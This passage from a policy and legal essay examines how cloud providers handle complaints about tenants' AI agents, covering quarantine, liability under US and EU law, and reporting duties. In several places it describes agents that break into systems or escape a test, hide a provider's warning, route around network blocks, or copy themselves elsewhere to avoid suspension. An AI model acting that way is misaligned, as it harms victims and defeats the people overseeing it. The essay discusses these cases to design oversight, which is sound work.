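Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, openly sell tolerance of abuse. They charge extra to ignore complaints, or they forward a complaint to the customer and move the customer to a new address. Some rent their machines from ordinary providers through shell companies, so complaints go to a reseller who discards them. In February 2025 the US Treasury, with Britain and Australia, sanctioned one such host, the Russian company Zservers, and that July it sanctioned another, Aeza Group.

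A duty to answer complaints would have little effect on hosts like these, which already break the law or operate where nobody enforces it. Van Eeten and colleagues thought that regulation would miss rogue internet providers for the same reason. The companies that connect such hosts or rent machines to them are easier to reach, as Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric were. A duty for cloud providers could therefore include acting against a reseller that repeatedly ignores complaints, even when each complaint is about one of the reseller's customers.

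### One complaint about an agent

Suppose the shipping line's staff discover at 09:00 that somebody entered a forbidden part of their system at 02:14. They trace the network address to a cloud provider and send the provider a complaint with extracts from their logs. Someone on the provider's abuse staff reads it at 15:00.

Almost 13 hours have passed by the time anybody at the provider opens the complaint. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions in a little over four days, or roughly three a minute. At that pace, an agent would have taken about 2,300 actions in those 13 hours. Livingood and colleagues noticed the same problem with bots, which can do damage while a provider waits for further confirmation.

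The provider first has to find out which tenant was using the address at 02:14. A home connection may keep its address for weeks, but a cloud tenant can rent a machine for ten minutes, and the provider may then give the address to someone else. If staff check the wrong time, they might blame the wrong tenant. They need a record of when each tenant started and stopped using an address, and the complaint has to give its time zone. Livingood and colleagues advised internet providers to keep such records for as long as they need them to trace infections, but no longer.

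Shared addresses make the search harder. Hundreds of the programs a provider runs for its tenants may connect to the internet through one address. The provider can tell their connections apart by port numbers, which are a bit like office extension numbers, but only if it has logged them and the victim has recorded the port. For a business with 500 users behind one address, Livingood and colleagues suggested sending the details, including the port, to the business's network administrator. In the cloud, that administrator might be the software company that runs agents for 5,000 small businesses from one account. It would have to search its own logs to find which business's agent was responsible.

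Next the provider warns the tenant. Livingood and colleagues pointed out that a bot with access to the customer's email could delete the warning before the customer saw it. The importer's agent reads the importer's mail as part of its job, so it might file the warning as unimportant or reply that the problem is being handled. The provider should therefore phone a named person, or at least require an answer through a log-in that the agent doesn't have. If the evidence pointed to fraud, the provider might skip the warning.

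If nobody answers, the provider can limit what the machine sends out, the closest cloud equivalent of a walled garden. It might block all new connections except those to a short list of services, or block only connections to the shipping line, which is less disruptive but easier to evade. When internet providers stopped infected computers from sending mail directly, the bots often switched to the providers' own mail servers, and van Eeten and colleagues saw spam return to its previous volume within about a month. An agent that can try other routes for itself might get around a block within minutes.

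For some agents, the provider could block only the connection to the model developer. This would stop the importer's agent while leaving any other programs on the machine running. It wouldn't work if the agent had its model on the same machine or could reach one through another company. Limits on outgoing traffic also wouldn't help the dental clinics, whose agent is deleting X-rays inside the provider's own storage service. The provider would have to suspend that agent's permission to delete.

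The next step is suspension, but stopping one machine may not be enough, because an agent with the tenant's log-in can start another in a different region. The provider may also have to disable the log-in, and perhaps every key made with it. If the agent has already copied itself to a second cloud provider, the first provider can only tell the second what it knows.

A cloud provider has to preserve records before suspension, though most lists put that step last. Stopping a machine erases its memory, and deleting it may erase its temporary disk, along with the best evidence of whether an agent was involved and who gave it instructions. Livingood and colleagues compared an infected computer to a crime scene, which nobody should clean until the police have collected what they need. Unlike an internet provider, a cloud provider can copy a tenant's disk without visiting anyone's home. It could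 seal the copy unread and delete it after a fixed period unless a court or the tenant asked for it.

Most of these steps could run automatically in the first few minutes, if the provider chose only those it could easily reverse. Software could match a well-formed complaint to a tenant, seal a copy of the tenant's disk and block the tenant's connections to the complainant while a person read the evidence. More drastic steps could wait for that person's decision.

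### Suspending the wrong tenant

Quarantine can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In an earlier phase of Çetin and colleagues' study, before the provider improved its warning, 18 of 97 quarantined customers said they couldn't work, 13 complained about the disruption and 5 threatened to leave. The angriest were running small businesses on home connections and had lost money. All of these customers had an infected device, and anyone quarantined by mistake would have had even more reason to complain.

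Far more people can depend on a cloud account. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members couldn't get into their accounts for about a week. The cause was a configuration error, not abuse, but mistakenly suspending the whole account would have locked the members out in the same way. In the school district's case, parents might be unable to check whether school was open.

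How sure the provider should be depends on how much the step would cost an innocent tenant. Let p be the probability that the complaint is right, H the further harm that the step would prevent, and C its cost to an innocent tenant. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the attack would do another $20,000 of damage. A traffic limit that would cost an innocent tenant $1,000 is worthwhile if the complaint has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. A suspension that would cost the tenant $20,000 needs more than a 50 per cent chance. An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time, like the one in the first row of the earlier table on false alarms, could therefore justify the limit but not the suspension. The calculation assumes that both steps would stop the attack, and real costs are hard to estimate quickly,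 but it explains why providers need intermediate steps between receiving a complaint and closing an account.

A provider left to itself may choose differently, because it bears few of these costs. Under terms like AWS's, a wrongly suspended tenant can usually recover no more than a year's fees, and a small tenant's fees are very low. The victim of an attack usually has no contract with the provider. So a provider might ignore complaints to save on staff, or suspend small tenants quickly because investigating them would cost more than they bring in.

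False complaints are another risk. A shop could try to get a rival suspended during the Christmas season by inventing an attack and attaching plausible logs. In 1997 Crocker worried that people would flood the abuse mailbox with junk, and an AI model can now write thousands of detailed complaints that look genuine. Providers can check many of them against their own connection records and reject a complaint if the records show that the tenant's machine never contacted the complainant.

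The provider in Çetin and colleagues' study offered a fairly good model for appeals. Customers could release themselves at once by filling in a form about what they had done to fix the problem. After two quarantines within 30 days, they lost this option and had to ask the abuse staff. All customers were released after 30 days in any case. In an earlier study of 1,736 quarantines, Çetin and others (2018) found that 71 per cent of users had cleaned up during their first quarantine, even though about two-thirds released themselves.

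A cloud provider could let the dental clinics or the school release themselves from quarantine in the same way, as long as a person made the request. Livingood and colleagues advised checking that such a request came from the customer, not the bot, and an agent could fill in a form much more convincingly than a bot could in 2012. Automatic release would be a poor choice for the defunct start-up, because its agent would only have to wait. Suspected fraudsters should also have to deal with a member of staff.

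A suspended tenant needs to know what the provider saw and when, unless telling them would harm an investigation. They also need their files kept safe while they appeal, and someone to talk to. Customers interviewed by Çetin and colleagues asked to be able to reach abuse staff in the evening or at the weekend. That might matter more than a formal right of appeal to a business that has lost its website on a Friday night.

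### What hosts offer for complaints about agents

Victims of agents can complain through the channels that hosts already have for other abuse, such as AWS's form, and those complaining to Google Cloud can cite its rule on agents. But the lack of a deadline for investigating complaints matters more when the culprit is an agent. An agent taking three actions a minute could take more than 8,000 in the two business days that AWS's slower procedure for forbidden content allows, unless someone at AWS decided to treat it as a security risk.

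In *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, a 2026 opinion article in CircleID, Justin Philip Flores proposes borrowing more from email. Mail companies verify where a message came from, exchange reports about senders and refuse mail from those with a bad reputation. Flores wants companies that serve AI models to meet similar requirements and suggests that governments buy only from those that do. He has written a technical specification for this and declares his interest in it.

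His proposal is mainly about harmful output from chatbots, but a version for agents could be useful. If websites reported misbehaving agents in a common format, more sites would refuse traffic from a cloud provider whose tenants caused many complaints. Experience with email suggests that this would motivate ordinary providers to act, but also that innocent tenants would suffer from their neighbours' bad reputations, especially where hundreds of them share an address.

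A simpler improvement would be a complaint form designed for the way agents work. It could ask for the address, port number, exact time and time zone, log lines, any identifier the agent presented, and whether the harm was still going on. The last answer would let the provider deal with the most urgent complaints first. The form shouldn't ask victims to show that an AI agent was responsible, because a victim like the shipping line can't know that, and the provider can start looking for the tenant without it.

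## When a provider is liable for what its tenants do

A provider that ignores the shipping line's complaint saves staff time, while the shipping line pays for the damage. Liability could move part of that cost to the provider, giving it a reason to read complaints quickly even if no law set a deadline. In the United States, a provider that does nothing about a harmful tenant seldom has to pay. In the European Union, a provider that ignores a clear complaint can lose its protection from claims. Legislators and judges developed both sets of rules mainly for defamatory posts, pirated music and other stored material, so it is uncertain how they apply to a program that acts.

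### When a third party should have to prevent harm

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have prevented. He was thinking of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to the internet and quoted Kraakman's four conditions, which are roughly these:

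1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeeper has too little private reason to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whichever other suppliers the wrongdoer could use.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A fraudster who rents machines with a stolen card is hard to find and may have no money, so penalties don't deter him much. The provider, in turn, gains little by protecting the pensioners he writes to. It also may not be able to stop him reliably, because he can move to a host that tolerates abuse. How much work detection takes depends on how the provider learns of the harm. Checking a victim's complaint against connection records is quick, but searching a million tenants for a quiet intrusion produces mostly false alarms.

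Kraakman also distinguished three roles: whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds; and chaperones, who influence a client through a long, close relationship. A cloud provider could act as a bouncer or a whistleblower without knowing much about a tenant's business, but it would make a poor chaperone because it may never have spoken to the tenant.

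Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that internet providers should bear some responsibility for the viruses and worms their customers spread. They considered such liability unnecessary when the wrongdoer is easy to find and can pay, and everyone involved can negotiate easily, because the parties can then divide the losses by contract. Terms like AWS's already pass the provider's losses on to the tenant. But nobody can collect from a fraudster who has vanished or a start-up that has closed, and their victims had no contract with them.

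In such cases Lichtman and Posner considered whether the provider could detect or deter the harm, and whether liability would make it treat the harm as a cost of its business. They relied mostly on the first consideration. They suggested that an internet provider could compare a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, and phone the customer or slow the connection if something looked odd. They thought the argument for provider liability was weaker when people carelessly let a machine spread harm, because those people are usually easy to find and can pay for their small share of the harm. The school district with the hijacked server is in that position.

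A provider's ability to prevent harm isn't enough to justify making it liable. Lichtman and Posner pointed out that a telephone company could reduce crank calls by studying calling patterns, but only by invading its customers' privacy and blocking many legitimate calls. Gatekeeper liability also has to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than suing those directly responsible. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes this as hard to establish. In the July 2026 incident, investigators could identify the operator, OpenAI, and it could afford to pay, so making Modal liable as well would have added little. The case for provider liability is much stronger when nobody can find the operator.

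### Pricing one precaution

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as a comparison of costs. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Few precautions work every time, so P here should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

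Suppose a provider opens 100,000 accounts a month, and 10 of them go on to attack strangers, with each account causing an average loss of $20,000. The provider could limit how many outside computers a new account may contact in its first week. Running the limit costs the provider $20,000 a month. It also hinders 2,000 innocent tenants, who each lose $30 worth of time asking staff to lift it. The total burden is $80,000 a month, or 80 cents per new account.

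If the limit stops half of the attacks, the probability that a given account will attack someone falls by 0.00005. Multiplying that by $20,000 gives $1 per account. Since 80 cents is less than $1, the provider would be negligent to skip the limit.

The table shows the monthly totals for this limit, for the same limit with fewer attacks, and for a stricter precaution.

| Precaution | Attacks without it | Share it stops | Cost to provider | Cost to innocent tenants | Loss it prevents | Required by the formula? |
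|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing connections | 10 | 50% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Limit on outgoing connections | 5 | 50% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Staff approve every new account | 10 | 90% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $180,000 | No |

The last row shows how liability can make a provider too strict. A provider that had to pay for every attack, however careful it had been, would save $180,000 in damages by spending $100,000 to have staff approve every account, but the delays would cost its tenants another $400,000. Under a negligence rule, a court should count the tenants' costs and not expect those approvals. But a provider that can't predict what the court will expect may be too strict anyway.

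Lichtman and Posner thought critics exaggerated this risk. They argued that viruses also drive customers away, and do so indiscriminately, whereas a liable provider can charge more to customers who seem risky. If the extra cost still pushed useful customers offline, they preferred a subsidy to weaker liability. Another objection is that potential victims would stop protecting themselves. They compared this problem to road accidents, where drivers are liable but a careless pedestrian may recover less. A court could likewise reduce the shipping line's award if the company had left the forbidden part of its system poorly protected.

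The formula is more useful to legislators than to the shipping line's lawyers, because an American court has to find that the provider owed the victim a duty of care before it asks whether the provider was careless. Courts rarely require one party to control another for a stranger's benefit without a special relationship, and they often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

### What knowledge means in American law

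Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The term is broad and can include hosts. The protection doesn't depend on what the provider knew. In 1997 an appeals court applied it to America Online even though a man had notified the company of false and damaging posts about him. Exceptions to Section 230 include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

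Copyright therefore has its own rules. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A host that has actual knowledge of specific infringing material must remove it quickly. A general awareness that infringement occurs does not count as actual knowledge, but the host must not ignore facts that make infringement obvious. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it can control, and it must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances".

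For other wrongs, victims have tried to show that a company aided and abetted its users. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for hosting the group's material. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation, meant to help the wrong succeed, and they had treated Islamic State's accounts like everyone else's. The Court also noted that the plaintiffs had not identified any duty for a company to cut off customers after discovering that they were using its service illegally.

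The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limits on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent it 163,148 notices linking subscribers' network addresses to piracy. Cox sent warnings, suspended some accounts and considered closing an account after 13 notices. In that time it closed only 32 accounts for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

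All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026) observed in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older test, which based liability on knowing about the infringement and materially contributing to it.

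Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with the majority's rule, which she wrote made the safe harbour obsolete because providers no longer had any realistic liability to escape. Under that rule, she said, a provider could knowingly sign up a customer whom a rival had cut off after years of piracy. Offering cloud providers a safe harbour in return for good procedures would likewise give them little reason to improve unless they could be liable without it.

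Sotomayor would have applied the law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what someone knew. She gave the example of handing a gun to a person who is certain to shoot someone. In her view, Cox knew which connection had been used but not who in the household had used it. A cloud provider may know more, because it can trace a good complaint to one tenant and one machine. But it may still not know whether the tenant, the tenant's agent or an intruder is responsible. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, which only one other justice joined, a provider that left the machine running after several detailed complaints would be in a weaker position than Cox.

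*Cox* is a copyright ruling, and a provider's knowledge can still matter more under other laws. In *Louis Vuitton Malletier v. Akanoc Solutions Incorporated*, a jury in 2009 ordered hosting companies to pay the luxury brand $32.4 million after they failed to remove websites selling counterfeits (Pavero, 2011). An appeals court later cut the award to $10.8 million but upheld the main finding. Most of the award was for trademark infringement, and trademark law can make a company liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows is infringing.

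### A host that took part

According to the FTC (2010), the US consumer-protection agency, the hosting company Pricewert, also known as 3FN, ignored complaints, advertised in a chat room for spammers, and moved criminal customers to new network addresses when others tried to have them taken down. In message logs, its senior staff talked with botnet operators about how to configure the botnets. The FTC alleged that servers at Pricewert controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs, and argued that Pricewert's conduct was an unfair business practice.

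The FTC went to court without telling Pricewert, and in June 2009 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an emergency order. The *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required data centres and the networks that connected Pricewert to the internet to disconnect it immediately, without warning it. They also had to preserve records, and the networks had to suspend Pricewert's addresses without reassigning them. Any of these companies that kept serving Pricewert after learning of the order would have been violating it. The court didn't need to find that the companies had already done anything wrong.

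On 15 June, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then issued a *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) that, according to the FTC, required the data centres and connecting networks to stop serving Pricewert. In 2010 the court made its ban permanent and ordered Pricewert to hand over $1.08 million. The emergency order had covered every machine Pricewert ran, so any law-abiding customers would have lost service too.

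Pricewert would probably lose today too, because it encouraged the abuse. The case is much less useful against an ordinary cloud provider that is slow to answer complaints.

### The European exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts, including cloud providers, from liability for what their customers store, as long as they have no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. A host that gains such knowledge keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. For damages claims, a host can also lose the exemption if it knew facts that made the illegality apparent.

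The Act requires hosts to offer an electronic way to complain. A complaint gives a host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Hosts must decide on complaints in a timely and careful way and tell the complainant the outcome. A separate article requires them to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

EU countries may not require cloud providers to monitor everything their customers store or transmit, or to make general searches for signs of illegal activity. A national law requiring providers to search all tenants for harmful agents would therefore almost certainly break EU law. The ban doesn't stop authorities from requiring a provider to investigate a particular machine, and the EU could change its own rule. Requiring providers to keep connection records and open them only after a complaint is easier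 to reconcile with the ban, though privacy law sets separate limits. The United States has no equivalent ban covering every kind of harm, but its constitutional limits on searches could restrict a similar duty to search tenants.

### The shipping line's complaint in two legal systems

Suppose the provider reads the shipping line's complaint at 15:00 and does nothing for two days. In that time the importer's agent changes cargo bookings, which costs the shipping line $200,000. If the importer can pay and its contract with the provider resembles AWS's, the importer should end up bearing the loss, whether the shipping line sues the importer or the provider.

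If the importer has no money, the shipping line may sue the provider. In an American court, the provider would probably invoke Section 230. The shipping line would reply that its claim has nothing to do with publishing, and the court might agree. But the shipping line would still need to show that the provider owed it a duty of care or meant to help the agent. The provider would probably win, because two days of inaction suggest indifference, which is not enough under *Taamneh* and *Cox*.

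Suppose both companies are in the EU. The provider must have a complaint form, confirm that it received the complaint, and reach a decision. Whether the complaint gives it actual knowledge depends on how obvious the illegality is. The importer has a valid log-in for the shipping line's system, and only their agreement shows which parts are forbidden. The provider hasn't seen that agreement, so it could reasonably ask for more evidence. If the logs instead showed the agent trying thousands of stolen passwords, the illegality would be obvious and the provider would have to act quickly, though the Act sets no exact deadline.

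If the provider suspended the machine, it would have to tell the importer why. If it ignored an obvious attack for two days, it would probably lose the exemption. To hold the provider liable, the shipping line would still need a claim under national law, such as Dutch negligence law. Regulators could separately fine the provider up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to handle complaints properly.

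### Whether these rules cover an agent's actions

All of this assumes that the rules apply to an agent's actions. The Digital Services Act's hosting exemption covers liability for stored information. That includes the agent's program, its instructions and any files it has stolen, but it may not include actions such as logging in to the shipping line's system at 02:14.

A court could still extend the hosting exemption to running a tenant's program, because the Act's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal in relation to an activity, and the test of a host's knowledge refers to illegal activity. The Act's separate exemption for companies that only transmit data might cover the traffic leaving the machine. But running the program fits neither category well. Anyone filing a complaint is also asked for the "exact electronic location" of the content, such as a web address.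 For an intrusion, the nearest equivalent is a network address and a time.

Section 230 has a similar gap. In 2019 an appeals court ruled that it did not protect Airbnb and HomeAway from a Californian city's rule against taking bookings for unlicensed homes. The court reasoned that the rule governed transactions and did not require the companies to remove any listings. The shipping line could likewise argue that it wants the provider to stop running a program, not to remove information. The provider could reply that stopping the program means disabling something its tenant uploaded.

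Section 230 may not protect providers that host models, because a model's answers may not count as information from someone else. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect companies from claims about what their own generative AI produces. A provider that only rents out machines has a stronger case for protection than one whose model generated the agent's next step.

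If neither law covers an agent's actions, a provider in the EU loses its protection from liability, and a victim may lose the complaint procedure. In the United States, a victim would still need to show that the provider had a duty or acted with intent. Legislators could avoid this uncertainty by basing the duty on the provider's conduct, such as continuing to run a machine that is attacking others, whether or not any stored file is illegal.

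### When not looking pays

If liability depends on knowledge, a provider can reduce its risk by learning less. Two early American defamation cases show this. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a newsletter it carried, because it acted like a bookseller and did not screen what it distributed. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy, which advertised itself as a family service and screened its message boards, was liable for posts as a newspaper would be. Zittrain notes that the Prodigy court recognised that the company might respond by becoming more passive.

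Congress reversed that result with Section 230, which also protects good-faith decisions to block objectionable material. The Digital Services Act gives more limited protection. Hosts don't lose their exemption from liability merely because they investigate voluntarily, in good faith and with care.

| Rule | If the provider knows of a wrong and does nothing | If it looks for wrongs voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
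| Section 230 | It usually keeps its protection | The law protects good-faith blocking |
| US copyright safe harbour | A host loses the safe harbour, but since *Cox* its inaction alone does not make it liable | The law protects good-faith removal |
| US aiding and abetting | It is not normally liable without intent to help | There is no special protection |
| EU Digital Services Act | It loses the exemption, and national law decides whether it is liable | Looking does not itself end the exemption, but ignoring what it finds can |

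The European protection therefore still gives providers some reason not to look for harm. A provider could run the detector described earlier, which raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, without losing its exemption, but a tenant's victim could later argue that an alarm had made the harm apparent. The provider would have to investigate every alarm or accept that risk, while a competitor without a detector would only have to deal with complaints. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by protecting providers that review their alarms within a reasonable time, even if they sometimes reach the wrong conclusion.

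Providers may also choose technology that keeps them from knowing what their tenants do. Lichtman and Posner wanted courts to be sceptical of companies that limit their own ability to detect wrongs, and cited a 2003 ruling that a file-sharing service could not gain immunity by using encryption to hide its users' infringement from itself. Confidential computing is a harder case because tenants with medical or financial records have good reasons to want it. Treating every provider that offers it as wilfully blind would penalise a useful protection.

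Victims' complaints are harder to avoid, since they reach the provider whether or not it monitors its tenants. A provider could still hide its complaint form or leave complaints unread, so a rule based on complaints has to require an accessible form and a timely answer.

### Whether anyone has committed a crime

Aiding and abetting also requires someone else to have committed a wrong, which is harder to show when an agent exceeded its instructions than when a person committed fraud. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant gained unauthorised access knowingly or intentionally. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that lawyers disagreed about whether AI companies could be found to have done so.

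Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the July incident would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not rely on the current Act in such cases. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, argued that a company could plead ignorance after a first incident but not after several similar ones.

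Kajunju's argument is reasonable when liability rests on carelessness. It is weaker for crimes that require intent, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems isn't the same as intending a particular break-in. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in Cox's case, although under a different law. If prosecutors can't prove intent by the company that ran the agent, they will have even more trouble proving it for the company that rented out the machine.

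Johnson also reports a suggestion that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC used the same power against Pricewert, and it would not have to prove a crime. But Pricewert's staff had worked with criminals, and a company whose agent escaped a test would have a better defence. None of these legal routes would clearly cover an agent with no operator, because only the companies that supplied it could be charged or sued.

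### Whose warning counts

A victim mainly wants the agent to stop, and may care only later about who pays. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws and other documents on AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may use it or on what evidence.

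Perez compares this with an escalator, which anyone may stop by pressing a red button. With an AI agent, a bystander may see the danger first but have no power to stop it. In July, for instance, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but couldn't stop them at OpenAI. Perez argues that the law has to settle whose knowledge counts in deciding whether to stop a system. Under AI laws that only require developers to assess or disclose risks, a bystander's warning has no legal effect, because nobody has to act on it or even reply. The Digital Services Act gives such warnings some effect, if the Act covers the agent's conduct.

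Legal authority would solve only part of the problem. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. In cases involving agents where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, not the legal power. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever possible, along with emergency authority to order infrastructure companies, which would include cloud providers, to stop one.

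The Pricewert order worked similarly. It required specified types of companies to disconnect a particular customer, preserve the evidence and not warn the customer beforehand. An order like this also means the provider doesn't have to judge a disputed complaint alone. But the FTC had spent time building its case, with help from security companies and a university researcher. An official could issue a useful order about an agent that acts every twenty seconds only if someone had already sent the evidence to the right office.

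## When a provider must report, and to whom

A reporting duty is meant to get evidence to the right office before anyone there knows to ask for it. American banks and internet companies have had such duties for decades, and European cloud providers must report serious failures of their own security. Neither these duties nor the newer laws on AI incidents require a cloud provider to report a tenant's agent simply for misbehaving. A few would apply if the misbehaviour took a particular form, such as storing images of child abuse or endangering someone's life.

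### Existing duties, part by part

Lawmakers who write a reporting duty have to decide what triggers it, who gets the report, how soon, and what the report must contain. They also have to decide whether the provider is safe from lawsuits and whether it may tell the customer.

American law requires an online provider, including a cloud host, to report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The law expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material, though many large platforms search voluntarily. Compelling providers to search would raise constitutional problems.

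The provider largely decides what to include in the report, and must preserve that material for a year. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure. The law protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports and does not forbid them from telling the user about them.

The threshold for a bank's suspicious activity report is lower. A bank must file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. "Reason to suspect" means that regulators can penalise a bank for missing what it should have noticed, so in practice it has to monitor its customers. The bank must send the report to FinCEN, an office of the US Treasury, within 30 days of detection, or 60 if it has no suspect. The report includes a written account of who did what, when and where, and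 why it looked suspicious. Customers can't sue the bank for reporting them, and the bank must not tell them about the report.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a host to report when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to life or safety. The host must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't identify the country, it can report to the authorities where it is established or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

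Two other laws deal with attacks on the reporting company itself. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a cloud provider must send its national cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. An incident counts as significant if, for example, it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but these requirements won't take effect until a detailed rule is in place. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council reported that this rule had been delayed until May.

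| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Protection for the reporter | May it tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, child abuse material | Actual knowledge, with no duty to search | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | From most lawsuits over the report | The law does not forbid it |
| US, suspicious activity | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect | FinCEN | 30 days, or 60 with no suspect | From lawsuits over the report | No |
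| EU, threats to life or safety | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | None specific to the report | The rule is silent |
| EU, NIS2 | A significant incident in the provider's own service | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Reporting does not in itself increase liability | Yes, and sometimes it must |
| US, critical infrastructure | A serious incident at the company itself | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | From lawsuits based on the report | The law does not forbid it |

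The two security laws would miss most harmful agents. When a fraudster rents a machine and uses it to write to pensioners, the provider's systems are working as intended. The school district's hijacked server comes closer to being covered, because somebody has broken into a machine the provider owns. But contracts like AWS's make the tenant responsible for the software on that machine, and one hijacked server would rarely disrupt the provider's own service.

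### What became of the reports

Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms combined reports about the same event. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. Officers said they had far more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which would lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic facts about the suspect or didn't explain why the platform had sent them. Estimates of the share of American reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5 to 8 per cent.

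Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million reports of AI-related abuse material in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected for training AI. NCMEC couldn't act on Amazon's reports because they didn't include the material's source. Amazon said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little. Amazon was scanning its own data, not its tenants' files, but a provider that reported every automated alarm about an agent could also produce many reports that the recipient can't act on.

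American banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about a tenth of such reports further.

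These percentages measure different things, and none of them is the share of reports that proved useful. Investigators also search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so a report that nobody read when it was filed may later identify a suspect's second account. Older reports about agents are less likely to help in this way, because cloud providers quickly reassign addresses from one customer to another.

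### Why higher fines can produce less information

One explanation for the flood of bank reports comes from Előd Takáts, an economist who published *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* in 2011. In his model, banks that fear fines report so much that the government can no longer tell which reports matter. It works as follows:

1. A bank monitors a transaction, which costs money, and forms a stronger or weaker suspicion. It is never certain.
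2. The bank decides whether to report the transaction. Each report has a cost.
3. The government can't verify how suspicious the bank really was. It uses the reports to choose what to investigate.
4. If the government later discovers money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Let q be the probability, in the bank's view, that a transaction is criminal, d the chance that an unreported crime comes to light, F the fine and c the cost of a report. In a simplified version of the model, the bank reports when the fine it expects for staying silent is greater than the cost of reporting:

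q × d × F > c

so it reports everything with a probability above c / (d × F). Raising the fine lowers that threshold, and the bank starts to report transactions it barely suspects.

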